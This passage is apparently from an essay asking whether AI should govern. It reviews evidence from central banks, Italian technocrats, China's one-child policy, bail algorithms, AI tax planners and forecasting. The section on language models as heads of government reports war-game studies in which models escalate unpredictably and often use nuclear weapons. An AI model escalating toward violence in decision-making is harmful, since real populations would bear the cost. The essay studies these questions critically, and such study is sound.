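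The main objection is that a government able to finish a good twenty-year project can also finish a bad one. Elections interrupt useful work, but they also stop foolish work before it uses up the remaining money. If citizens can dismiss the AI every four years, it faces much the same pressure as a politician, so the advantage largely disappears. If they can't dismiss it for a century, they have given up the power to change how they are governed, and the result doesn't meet the earlier definition of a golden age. A fixed term of ten or fifteen years might be a reasonable compromise, but human agencies can have long terms too.

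AI may be least reliable in emergencies, when central control is most attractive. Sætra reports that Covid-19 caused trouble for many machine-learning models trained on normal behaviour. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect local decisions to keep an advantage in turbulent times, when people must react quickly to what they see around them.

### Benefits of AI, and benefits of AI rule

Most of the golden age that supporters of AI rule describe could come from AI technology under ordinary governments. Supporters often present it as a single package of faster growth, longer lives, more leisure and peace, maintained by honest government, and count all of it in favour of AI rule.

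| Part of the golden age | What AI technology could contribute | What the government must do | Does AI need to be in power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Cheaper research, new products, more automated work | Keep markets open and spread the gains | No |
| Health | New drugs, earlier diagnosis | Approve treatments and pay for them | No |
| Leisure | Machines that do the dull work | Give people an income when they work less | No |
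| Honest administration | Software that flags rigged bids and lost files | Act on what the software finds | Perhaps, if officials refuse to act |
| Peace | Better monitoring and negotiation | Accept limits and enforce them | Perhaps, if states won't bind themselves |

A new vaccine illustrates the difference between the benefits of AI and the benefits of AI rule. An AI system might design the vaccine in a week, which requires laboratories and data but no political authority. A health ministry then has to buy the doses and get them to clinics, and an AI could help plan the deliveries. The system would need political power only to order people to take the vaccine over the objections of their elected government. Crediting AI rule with every life the vaccine saves would therefore overstate its benefits, since an AI could design the vaccine without ruling.

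AI rule should be compared with an elected government that has equally good AI. This removes most of the knowledge argument, because a government can take excellent advice without handing over the decision. It also removes much of the calculation argument. AI rule adds the ability to act when people reject good advice.

Politicians and voters sometimes reject expert advice because they are selfish or because the benefits would come after the next election. In those cases, AI rule could do some good. At other times they reject it because they want something different from what the adviser assumed, and overruling them would be a mistake. The two cases can look alike to outsiders. For example, residents who vote against a profitable quarry may be short-sighted, or they may value the hill more than the money.

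Governments could also use AI to help the public make better decisions. Schmidt and Sorota cite vTaiwan, a platform on which Taiwan used AI-powered tools for mass deliberation over how to regulate Uber. They think AI can let far more people take part by summarising thousands of comments and finding common concerns. Sætra also wants a technocracy in which more people have a say. He later warned in the Pondering AI podcast episode *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra* that "we should be wary of trying to go all out" on technocracy.

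However, it may be hard to get the benefits of the technology without some technocratic rule. Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018) argue in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* that gathering information in one place makes it easier to gather authority there too, which could lead to inequality and corruption. In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, Acemoglu (2023) grants that AI could in theory make central planning work, but warns that even benign centralisation has economic and political drawbacks. For example, a ministry that buys software to forecast food shortages will soon be able to see every shop's stock by the hour, and may before long start telling the shops what to order.

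## What does the record of rule by experts show?

Governments have already tried parts of what supporters of AI rule propose, using human experts. Democracies have put economists in charge of interest rates and, occasionally, the whole cabinet. Other governments have let engineers plan industries and family size. The evidence is hard to interpret, partly because governments often call in experts during a crisis, when conditions would have changed anyway.

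### Central banks

Politicians who control interest rates have a reason to lower them before an election. Cheaper borrowing creates jobs for a while and inflation later. Once firms and unions expect the inflation, they raise prices and wages in advance, and the country gets inflation without the extra jobs. Few will believe a government that promises to stop, because the temptation returns at the next election. The best-known remedy is to hand the decision to a central bank whose governors don't face voters. *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation* (2020) counts 266 changes to the legal independence of central banks between 1985 and 2012, 236 of them in developing countries.

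Inflation fell in much of the world over roughly the same period, but that doesn't prove that central bank independence lowered it. A country where voters are tired of inflation may make its central bank independent and also elect a government that spends less. Romelli (*The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design*, 2022) linked reforms in 154 countries to outside pressure, such as a loan from the International Monetary Fund, and to political events, such as a move to democracy. These loans usually require smaller deficits, which can themselves lower inflation.

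Researchers who try to allow for this problem disagree about the answer. Masciandaro and Romelli (2022), in *Dynamic Central Bank Independence Indices and Inflation Rate*, tracked changes in independence in 65 countries from 1972 to 2014. Their preliminary results suggest that it does lower inflation, in rich and developing countries alike. Crowdfund Insider's *ECB Official Argues For Central Bank Independence* relays a study that measured how far inflation missed its target after each reform, and which also favoured independence. (A central banker has an interest in that conclusion, though this doesn't make it wrong.)

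However, Garriga's *Central Bank Independence in the World. A New Dataset* added almost 100 countries that earlier work had usually overlooked, and found that the link between independence and inflation depends heavily on which countries are in the sample. *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation* modelled the causes of inflation explicitly and found no strong support for the idea that a long period of independence necessarily lowers inflation.

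One problem is that most of these studies measure central banks' legal independence rather than their independence in practice. SUERF's *Do Central Bank Reforms Lead to More Monetary Discipline* notes that governments in many countries have dismissed governors before their terms ended to gain more influence over monetary policy. Turkey's president removed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021, and official inflation passed 85% in October 2022, although energy prices also contributed. Independence probably helps where governments respect it, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

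Even a large effect would be little evidence that experts know best. A finance ministry can hire the same economists as a central bank, but the bank is more insulated from elections, so its record supports the argument from incentives more than the argument from knowledge. The bank's power is also limited. In Britain, for instance, the Treasury sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it, which is the fourth level of delegation, final decision-making.

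### Technocratic cabinets

Experts have also run whole governments, which is a much broader job. Since 1993 Italy has had four prime ministers from outside party politics, Carlo Azeglio Ciampi, Lamberto Dini, Mario Monti and Mario Draghi, and each held office for less than two years. Monti, an economist, took over in November 2011, when investors were demanding more than 7% a year to lend to Italy for ten years. He filled his cabinet with non-politicians, and within weeks they had raised the pension age.

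The reform left out people who had already agreed to quit their jobs and expected a pension under the old rules. They now had neither a wage nor a pension. The government first counted 65,000 of them, but the pensions agency later put the number as high as 390,000. Parliament then passed a series of laws to protect them.

Italy's borrowing costs did fall, but much of the fall came after July 2012, when Draghi, then head of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro, so it is hard to know how much credit Monti's ministers deserve. Voters gave them little credit in the February 2013 election, when Monti's coalition won about 10% of the vote and the new Five Star Movement, which campaigned against the whole political establishment, won about a quarter.

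Four cabinets are too few to support statistical conclusions. All four needed a majority in parliament, so they are examples of expert government under democratic control. Monti's experts made a serious mistake about pensions, but the people it hurt could protest, lobby and vote, and the first corrections came within a year.

### Growth under democracy and autocracy

Economists compare democracies with autocracies to see what happens when citizens can't dismiss their rulers. The comparison is an imperfect test of technocracy, since many autocrats aren't experts, but it does test the claim that governments do better when they needn't worry about elections.

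Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and recorded 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves back. Dictatorships tend to fall during recessions, so a new democracy may grow only because the recession ends. To account for this, the researchers compared countries whose GDP per head had followed a similar path in the previous four years, and allowed for lasting differences between countries. They estimate that 25 years after a lasting move to democracy, GDP per head is about 20% higher than it would otherwise have been. Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not appreciably richer after five or six years.

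Two other methods gave similar results. One used the fact that democracy spreads in regional waves, so a country may democratise because its neighbours did, for reasons unrelated to its own economy. Estimates in *Mastering Panel 'Metrics* (2019) run from 16% to 26%, depending on the statistical technique.

The main method assumes that countries about to democratise were not already heading for faster growth than otherwise similar countries. Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, reanalysed the same data without assuming that all countries share a trend, since some may be better placed to benefit from new technology. In a second version, they also let each economy return to its long-run path at its own speed.

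| Estimate | Immediate gain in GDP per head | Share of the gap to the long-run path closed each year | Long-run gain | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | 0.8% | 3.7% | 21% | 7% to 35% |
| Pesaran and Smith, separate trends | 0.9% | 16.4% | 6% | −1% to 13% |
| Pesaran and Smith, separate trends and speeds | 1.3% | 21.8% | 6% | 0% to 12% |

The long-run gain is the immediate gain divided by the share of the gap that closes each year. In the first row, 0.787 divided by 0.037 is about 21. The more slowly an economy closes its gap, the longer small yearly gains keep adding up, sometimes for decades. So the two teams roughly agree about democracy's immediate effect but disagree about how long it keeps building. A further version, limited to the 73 countries whose democratic status changed, gives 4%, which could also easily be zero.

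In *The Curse of Democracy*, Narita and Sudo (2021) reach the opposite conclusion for this century. Their middle estimate is that one standard deviation more democracy, about the difference between Mexico and Denmark, lowered growth by 2 percentage points a year from 2001 to 2019. They use old facts that helped shape today's politics, such as how many European settlers died of disease in each colony, or whether a country inherited British law. This works only if those facts affect recent growth through democracy alone, but a climate that killed settlers could also make workers ill today. They admit that none of their five methods is ideal, and argue that the flaws should push the estimates in different directions. This is only partly reassuring, because most of the methods draw on colonial history, which affected far more than elections.

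The growth figures may be wrong. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez compared reported growth with the increase in night-time light seen by satellite. For the same increase in light, autocracies report more growth than democracies, and he estimates that they overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. An autocracy that reports 5.4% would actually have grown by 4%. This would shrink the gap that Narita and Sudo found. It could also mean that Acemoglu and colleagues underestimate democracy's effect on growth, because a country that stops exaggerating when it democratises will appear to slow down.

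This evidence doesn't prove that elections make countries rich, but it gives even less reason to expect that abolishing them would speed up growth. Only one result suggests faster growth without elections, and it depends on disputable history and on figures that autocrats supplied.

### The autocratic gamble

Two groups of countries can have the same average growth but very different chances of disaster. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (2025) describes the wider spread of growth rates among autocracies, known as the "autocratic gamble", as one of the most firmly established facts in this research.

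The obvious explanation is that an autocracy depends more on who is in charge. This is hard to test because poor growth can cause a change of leader as well as result from one. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter*, got around this by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the economy. They compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after. Across all 57 deaths, the changes in growth varied about 31% more than one would expect from a country's ordinary ups and downs, and among autocrats about 62% more. They found no detectable effect in democracies.

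They estimate that an autocrat one standard deviation better than average adds 2.1 percentage points to annual growth. After twenty years, the economy would be about 50% larger than under an average autocrat. An autocrat one standard deviation worse than average lowers growth by a similar amount. In China, for example, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% after his death. The effects were strongest among autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature, which suggests that even weak checks make growth depend less on who rules.

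William Easterly has challenged this explanation. *Leader Value Added*, which he wrote with Pennings, tried to measure each leader's contribution to growth. It found that few leaders had a statistically significant effect, that autocrats were no more likely to have one than democrats, and that average growth during a leader's time in office is nearly useless for judging his contribution. Easterly's *Benevolent Autocrats* found that the wider spread under autocracy is real, but that growth varies far more within one ruler's term than between rulers. If the same ruler presides over a boom and a slump, his talent can't explain both. The spread might instead reflect poverty, civil war or dependence on one export, which often accompany autocracy.

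Gambling on an autocrat may be more likely to harm growth than to help it. Research quoted in *Against Benevolent Dictators* (2019) found that autocrats who harmed growth were significantly more common than chance would predict, but autocrats who helped it were not. Most of the few who seemed to help had taken over economies that were already growing well.

#### Singapore

Singapore is the strongest evidence that expert rule can work without much political competition, and evidence against the claim that unchecked power always ends badly. One party has governed since before independence in 1965. It recruited talented officials, paid them well and punished corruption, and GDP per head rose from roughly $500 to more than $80,000, not adjusted for inflation.

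But people chose Singapore as the example after seeing how it turned out. If there were fifty democracies and fifty autocracies, and both groups averaged 2% growth but the spread was three times as wide among the autocracies, nearly all of the ten fastest-growing countries would be autocracies, and so would nearly all of the ten slowest. Someone who studied only the fastest ten would wrongly conclude that autocracies grow faster on average. Avoiding this selection bias requires choosing the countries before knowing the results. In 1965 that would have meant following every poor country whose strong ruler promised development, including those that later became notorious.

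Singapore's rulers also had some reason to fear voters. Elections there heavily favour the ruling party, but the votes count. In 2011 the party's share of the vote fell to 60%, its lowest since independence, and the government responded by building more public housing and tightening the rules on foreign workers. Singapore is therefore weak evidence in favour of a ruler that nobody can remove, whether human or AI.

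#### Famines

Famines are the clearest evidence about the worst outcomes. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no major famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers report the first deaths, and a government that wants to survive the next election sends food. Planners have long had to deal with false figures from subordinates. In China between 1958 and 1961, local officials who feared missing their targets reported harvests that didn't exist, and nobody was free to publish the true figures. The state took grain based on the false reports, and tens of millions of people died.

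Sen's pattern is a correlation. Famines are rare, democracies are usually richer, scholars disagree about borderline cases, and most autocracies avoid famine too. Sen also stressed that independent India prevented famines but left enormous numbers of people malnourished, so elections and newspapers seem to protect people better from sudden disasters than from chronic hunger.

### China's one-child policy

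After Mao's death in 1976, China's new leaders wanted policy to be scientific. *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) describes how Song Jian, a leading missile scientist, persuaded them between 1978 and 1980 that limiting nearly every couple to one child was the only way out of a population crisis. Song had studied cybernetics, the science of controlling complex systems, in the Soviet Union. According to UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), Qian Xuesen, who had been Mao's trusted science adviser, backed him.

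*Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (Greenhalgh, 2003) traces the policy's core ideas to Western science, though the policy is often attributed to communist ideology. Song adapted work by the Club of Rome, the group behind well-known computer forecasts of global collapse. The policy is therefore a fair test of what experts can do when leaders believe them.

Song's approach resembled steering a missile. An engineer uses the missile's present position and speed to predict its path, then adjusts the thrust. A population model starts with the number of people at each age, moves everyone up a year, subtracts deaths and adds births. The planner adjusts the number of children per woman. If each woman has one child and half the children are girls, 100 women will have 50 daughters and 25 granddaughters. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that the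 formulas were the same as for missiles and only the inputs changed.

The arithmetic was correct, but there were no reliable population data to put into it. It also left out what families would do. Unlike missiles, they had their own wishes and could hide from officials. Many rural couples found it unthinkable to have only one child, since sons worked the land and supported their parents in old age. Officials enforced the limit with fines, sterilisations and forced abortions. Some parents used ultrasound to avoid having girls, and by the 2010 census there were about 118 newborn boys for every 100 newborn girls.

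A few people could object, and Liang Zhongtang, a critic of the plan, did so in key meetings but lost. Villagers could not vote against it, and no newspaper could campaign for them. Greenhalgh says in *Just One Child* that a handful of aerospace engineers hijacked population policymaking, though *Missile Science, Population Science* also credits the scientific approach with breaking a political deadlock.

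China took about 35 years to correct the one-child policy, which ended only in 2016. From 1984 the government let many rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. In 1985 Liang began a trial in Yicheng county that let couples have two children if they married late and spaced the births. The county's population went on to grow more slowly than the country's, so China's leaders had evidence for a milder policy for most of the time they enforced the harsh one. Fertility had already fallen from nearly six children per woman to under three during the 1970s, before the one-child limit, so it is hard to say how many births the limit prevented.

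Singapore made a milder version of the same mistake. In 1972 the government urged couples to stop at two children, and births soon fell too low. It didn't reverse course until 1987, which was still slow for a country known for its good officials, and births never recovered.

### Project Cybersyn

In Chile, the experts had much less power. Salvador Allende, a socialist elected president in 1970, was nationalising industries faster than his officials could learn to run them. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer in the state development agency, wrote to ask the British management theorist Stafford Beer for help. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* recounts what they tried to build.

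Factories would send daily production figures to a mainframe computer in Santiago by telex, an early way of typing messages over telephone lines. The software would predict each figure and test whether a surprising one was a blip or the start of a trend, so that officials could attend only to the factories in trouble. Officials would also try out policies in a simulator and watch the whole economy from an operations room. On the scale of five levels of delegation, the system was only an adviser.

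Chile had four mainframes, and Beer got time on one. He also found 400 telex machines that the previous government had bought and never installed, and these turned out to be the most useful part of the project. In October 1972 truck owners went on strike to cripple the economy, and the government used the telex network to learn which roads were open and where fuel was needed. People did this by typing messages to each other, without any of the project's forecasting. By Beer's estimate the network carried 2,000 messages a day, and it helped the government survive.

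Cybersyn's designers had modelled production, but the country's crisis involved inflation, lack of foreign credit, falling copper prices, hoarding and the threat of violence. Flores came to think the system couldn't solve these problems. Beer instead became more ambitious and wanted workers to model their own factories. Unlike the Chinese villagers, Chile's opposition could object, and it attacked Cybersyn as surveillance that would increase government control. The army overthrew Allende's government on 11 September 1973, less than two years after Beer arrived, and the project ended.

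No correction ever happened, so we can't measure how long one would have taken. Cybersyn is popular with people on both sides of the calculation debate, but it can't settle whether computers can plan an economy, because the full system never ran in normal conditions. It does show that planners may have excellent information about factories and still monitor the wrong thing.

### What makes delegation safer?

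A common recommendation is to give experts a narrow goal, a measurable result and a mandate that others can revoke. Central banks fit this description well and are probably the most successful case. However, no study compares mandates with and without each of these features, and governments tend to delegate jobs that are easy to measure, so some of the success may come from the kind of job rather than from how the mandate is designed.

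The one-child policy had a narrow goal and a measurable result, and it shows why those two protections aren't enough. Officials could count births, which encouraged them to ignore everything they weren't counting. A narrow goal limits experts' task but not the damage they may do in pursuing it. Italy's technocrats had a very broad job and made a mistake that hurt hundreds of thousands of people, but parliament could repair it. If a country can have only one of the three protections, it should keep the power to revoke.

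It is less certain that unchecked expert rule widens the range of outcomes. The wide spread under autocracy, the leader-death study and the one-child policy all suggest that it does. But autocracy isn't the same as expert rule, and Easterly's objections leave open how much of the spread rulers cause. The evidence more firmly supports the conclusion that mistakes last longer when the people harmed by them can't remove those responsible.

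That conclusion carries over to AI fairly well, because it concerns the arrangement more than the ruler's personality. An AI given Song's equations and goal would have recommended much the same policy. Better data might have revealed the missing girls sooner, but China's leaders took decades to change course even with a census and a trial county.

The evidence on motives applies less well to AI, which might have neither the greed nor the fear that often makes dictators cling to power. But human rulers make different mistakes from one another. In 2012 a bad finance minister could ruin one country's budget. If fifty finance ministries relied on the same AI model, one flaw could affect them all at once, leaving fewer unaffected countries to learn from. Jones and Olken could detect the effect of leaders only because a dead autocrat's successor was a different person. An AI system's successor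 could come from the same company and be trained on the same data, so replacing the system might not help much.

An AI central bank would also make political interference easier to hide. A president who wants cheaper borrowing before an election has to dismiss the governor, which quickly becomes public. If software set the rate, he might only need someone to edit its instructions.

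## Do AI systems make better public decisions than officials?

The best evidence comes from bail decisions, which are easier to check than most government decisions. When police in the United States arrest someone, a judge decides, often within minutes, whether that person can wait for trial at home, must pay a deposit first, or has to stay in jail. The judge is trying to predict whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. If the defendant goes home, it becomes clear within months whether the judge was right.

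### Bail in simulation

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand arrests in New York City. They had to deal with a gap in the data, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

To get around this, they used the fact that cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, and that some judges released many more people than others. They started with defendants released by lenient judges, because they knew how those defendants had behaved, and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until as many people were jailed as under a stricter judge. If the algorithm chose better than the stricter judge, the people left free would commit less crime than those the stricter judge released.

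*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that the largest simulated gains from using AI were either a 24.7% cut in crime with the number of people in jail held constant, or a 41.9% cut in incarceration with crime held constant. "Crime" here mostly means missing a court date, so the first figure doesn't mean a similar fall in offences such as mugging.

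Judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release risky people whose latest offence was minor and to jail safer people whose latest offence sounded serious. Stricter judges jailed extra people at every level of risk rather than concentrating on the riskiest defendants. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, also did better than them, presumably because it applied their usual habits more consistently.

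Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing those judges' mistaken decisions would help, but whether replacing every decision would help depends on how someone weighs reducing crime against keeping people out of jail.

### Risk scores in real courts

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consult a risk score before setting bail. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges changed how they set bail, but released only slightly more people and drifted back towards their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial did not fall. The law also changed other things, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the score.

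Virginia gave judges risk scores to use in sentencing. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared nonviolent offenders just below the cutoff for a recommendation to avoid prison with nearly identical offenders just above it. Those below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so the scores did influence judges. But overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

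Age explained much of this. Young people reoffend more, so the tool rated them as risky, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for mercy. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. A judge may know that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think prison is the wrong place for him, so not all of this leniency is necessarily bad prediction.

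In the journal version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strictly following the tool would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that it would have slightly increased reoffending.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses the cleanest test, a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge saw a risk score in about half of 1,891 bail hearings, chosen at random. No one can observe whether a detained person would have offended if released, but randomisation helps because both halves should contain the same share of people who would. If fewer people offend after release in one half, the judge must have identified more of the risky people there.

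The scores did not make the judge more accurate. The judge's decisions matched the score's recommendations 70% of the time without seeing the score and 75.5% of the time after seeing it. The score alone would have done worse than the judge, largely because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved without it. A language model also did worse. These results come from interim data from one county, using a simple nine-factor score and a language model that is now old.

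*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The other judges did better than the algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges paid more attention to violence and aggravating circumstances, while the less successful ones jailed people with out-of-state addresses, a weak indicator of risk. The sample had only 62 judges, so the successful group may have been about six people.

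#### Why the gains shrank

The New York simulation replaced the judge, whereas real courts gave the judge advice, which can help only when it changes the judge's decision. Judges also had goals that the simulation left out, such as mercy for the young, so some of the "mistakes" it corrected may have been deliberate.

Courts also used weaker tools than the modern machine-learning model Kleinberg's team built. Most use something closer to a points table, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. When comparing a defendant who later missed court or reoffended with one who didn't, the usual bail tools give the first a higher risk score between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a better model might not help much in every court. Stevenson and Doleac built their own for Virginia, and even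 under ideal conditions it explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

Judges also have their careers to consider. Releasing someone who then commits a murder could lead to an attack ad, while keeping a harmless person in jail for six weeks is unlikely to. A low risk score gives the judge some defense if a release goes wrong. The economist Alex Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, and argues that reduced liability could explain the increase. Virginia's legislature introduced risk scores for sex offenders so that judges could give the most dangerous ones longer sentences, but sentences for sex offenders fell overall, perhaps for a similar reason.

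These problems are mostly about getting humans to use good advice, which supporters of AI rule could take as a reason to remove the humans. Removing them might have worked in New York, but it would have made decisions worse in Wisconsin. The algorithms were different, so a city that wants to hand bail decisions to an algorithm needs evidence about that particular algorithm.

### Taxes and redistribution

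A bail algorithm predicts behaviour under rules somebody else wrote. Two well-known projects let AI write the rules.

*The AI Economist* (2020) set up a small simulated economy in which software workers gathered materials, traded and built houses. The workers learned by trial and error how to do well for themselves. A second AI, the planner, learned to set their taxes and was rewarded for a combination of equality and productivity. Each time the taxes changed, the workers adapted, and the planner adapted in turn. Its taxes improved the balance between equality and productivity by 16% compared with a leading tax formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez.

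The workers also learned to dodge tax by alternating low and high incomes. If the tax is 1 on an income of 10, 20 on an income of 50 and 30 on an income of 90, a worker who earns 50 every year pays 40 over two years. A worker who earns 10 one year and 90 the next earns the same total but pays 31. In a later version, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) found that the planner kept its advantage despite such tricks. The planner also found the best tax in very simple economies, where economists already know what it is.

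But as with bail, the gain was smaller when humans were involved. When people recruited online played the game, the AI's taxes did only about as well as Saez's on equality and productivity, although they did better on a measure that gives more weight to the poor.

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues at DeepMind had groups of four people play an investment game for money. Some players started with more coins than others. Each chose how many to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among the players. The researchers trained an AI on how people played and voted to produce a rule intended to win votes.

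Its rule based returns mainly on the share of their coins that players contributed, so a poor player who gave two coins out of two counted as more generous than a rich one who gave five out of ten. Players who kept most of their money got little back. In head-to-head votes, most players preferred this rule to several standard ones, including equal shares and giving each player a return on exactly what they put in.

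This approach does more than the AI Economist to find out what people want, but a majority vote leaves a lot out. A rule that 60% of players like could be terrible for the other 40%. Players also knew the whole economy, which had only four people and one decision, while a finance minister knows much less about a real one.

Researchers have since made the settings more realistic. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Karten and colleagues replaced the simple workers with language models given backgrounds based on census data, and again found taxes that beat Saez's formula, though only in simulation. The DeepMind group moved to a game in which people share a resource that runs out if they take too much. Its AI learned to allocate the resource so that people kept cooperating.

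*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes an AI mediator that wrote statements meant to win the support of people who disagreed about a political question. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants rather than professionals, so this is decent evidence that AI can draft a compromise, but weaker evidence that it does so better than an experienced civil servant.

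### Language models as judges and advisers

Judges already consult language models. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) lists a Colombian judge who used one to help make a ruling in 2023 and a US federal appeals judge who in 2024 began asking them for second opinions on the meaning of words. Schneier and Sanders point out that judges may have no duty to disclose this, so the known cases are probably a small share of the total.

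In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested whether GPT-4o decides cases the way judges do. They gave it a fictional war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent favoured him. Sympathy influenced the judges more than precedent did. GPT-4o followed precedent and mostly ignored sympathy, as law students had.

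*Silicon Formalism*, a 2026 follow-up, used a car-accident case whose outcome depends on which state's law applies. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while federal judges had done so only about half the time. But the test was narrow, with only a handful of made-up cases, and "correct" meant following the formal rule. Some judges probably made mistakes, but others may have departed from the rule because the outcome seemed unfair, much as Virginia's judges did for teenagers. GPT-5's results should therefore impress people who want judges to apply the law as written, but may worry those who want judges to soften it in hard cases.

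Policy advice is harder to score because there is no agreed set of right answers. Le Coz and colleagues (2025), in *What Would an LLM Do?*, asked models to choose policies on homelessness in four cities and compared their choices with those of local experts. They found the results promising. However, this method measures agreement with experts, so a model that chose a better policy than the experts did would score lower for it. The researchers also tested the policies in a simulation, but the assumptions built into a simulation determine much of what works in it.

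### Language models as heads of government

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five language models in crisis simulations by putting them in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks.

Tests of newer models leave the question open. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in those with a deadline.

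These results are alarming, but they don't show that models are more warlike than presidents. Payne's games included no human leaders for comparison, and people in war games also do things they would never do in office. A model may treat the exercise as a game to win. I think the effect of the deadline matters more than the 95%, because it means that a small change in the set-up can make a cautious system reckless.

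*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts with simulated teams of language models in a hypothetical crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on many choices but differed significantly on some individual actions, and different models differed from one another. The experts weren't heads of government, and the models were older ones. The evidence doesn't establish whether experts or models would handle a real crisis better, and there is no safe way to test this.

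### Forecasting

A government that predicts badly will choose bad policies even with good intentions. Forecasting also allows a fair comparison, because people and machines can predict the same event before anyone knows the outcome. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecast is 70% and the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

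In October 2025, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) scored 0.081 on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, which adjusts for the difficulty of the questions. The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower scores are better). The models were improving steadily, and the institute extrapolated that they would catch up around the end of 2026. GPT-4.5 is several generations old, so the gap is probably smaller now and may be gone. A system from the start-up Mantic finished eighth in a 2025 forecasting tournament on Metaculus, ahead of most human entrants.

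Superforecasters are also a demanding comparison. Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts found that many predicted little better than simple rules of thumb. A model nearly as good as a superforecaster may already forecast better than the people who brief ministers.

Policy requires a slightly different skill, though. Forecasters in a tournament predict whether unemployment will pass 6% by June. A minister wants to know what unemployment would be if she cut payroll taxes, and what it would be if she didn't. Only one of these will happen, so nobody can fully check the answer. Bail decisions pose the same problem, but there are hundreds of thousands of similar bail cases to help assess them.

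### From test scores to governing

In nearly all these tests, somebody chose the AI's goal in advance. The bail algorithm minimised missed court dates, and the AI Economist combined equality and productivity in a formula its designers wrote. A high score shows that the AI pursues its assigned goal well. Pournaras and colleagues warn that data-driven systems tend to neglect things like trust and friendship in favour of what they can measure, much as China's officials did when they counted births.

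People also adapt to rules, usually in ways the test didn't cover. The simulated workers in The AI Economist could shift income between years, but they couldn't hire accountants, move abroad or lobby the planner. If a county's software favours road builders who promise a two-year guarantee, every bidder will soon promise one, and some will go bankrupt before the guarantee ends. The same software that picked good firms last year may then pick bad ones. Officials have this problem too, but software that applies one known rule everywhere is easier to study and exploit than forty officials with different habits.

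Tests of AI decisions can miss rare disasters, which is probably the gap that matters most for AI rule. Suppose officials make 20 mistakes per 1,000 decisions and each mistake costs $100, for an average of $2 per decision. An AI makes half as many of these mistakes, which cost $1 per decision, but once in 100,000 decisions it makes a $1 million mistake, which adds an average of $10 per decision. The AI is more than five times as expensive as the officials, yet a test of 1,000 cases would have a 99% chance of including no disaster, which would make the AI look better. Even 1,000 decisions without a disaster are statistically compatible with a disaster rate of up to 3 in 1,000.

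Australia's automated debt system produced wrongful debts by applying one bad method to hundreds of thousands of people. Pournaras and colleagues note that extreme events, delays and network effects make social systems hard for machine learning to model. More data from ordinary days doesn't help much with modelling a bank run or a war.

### Which decisions should AI make?

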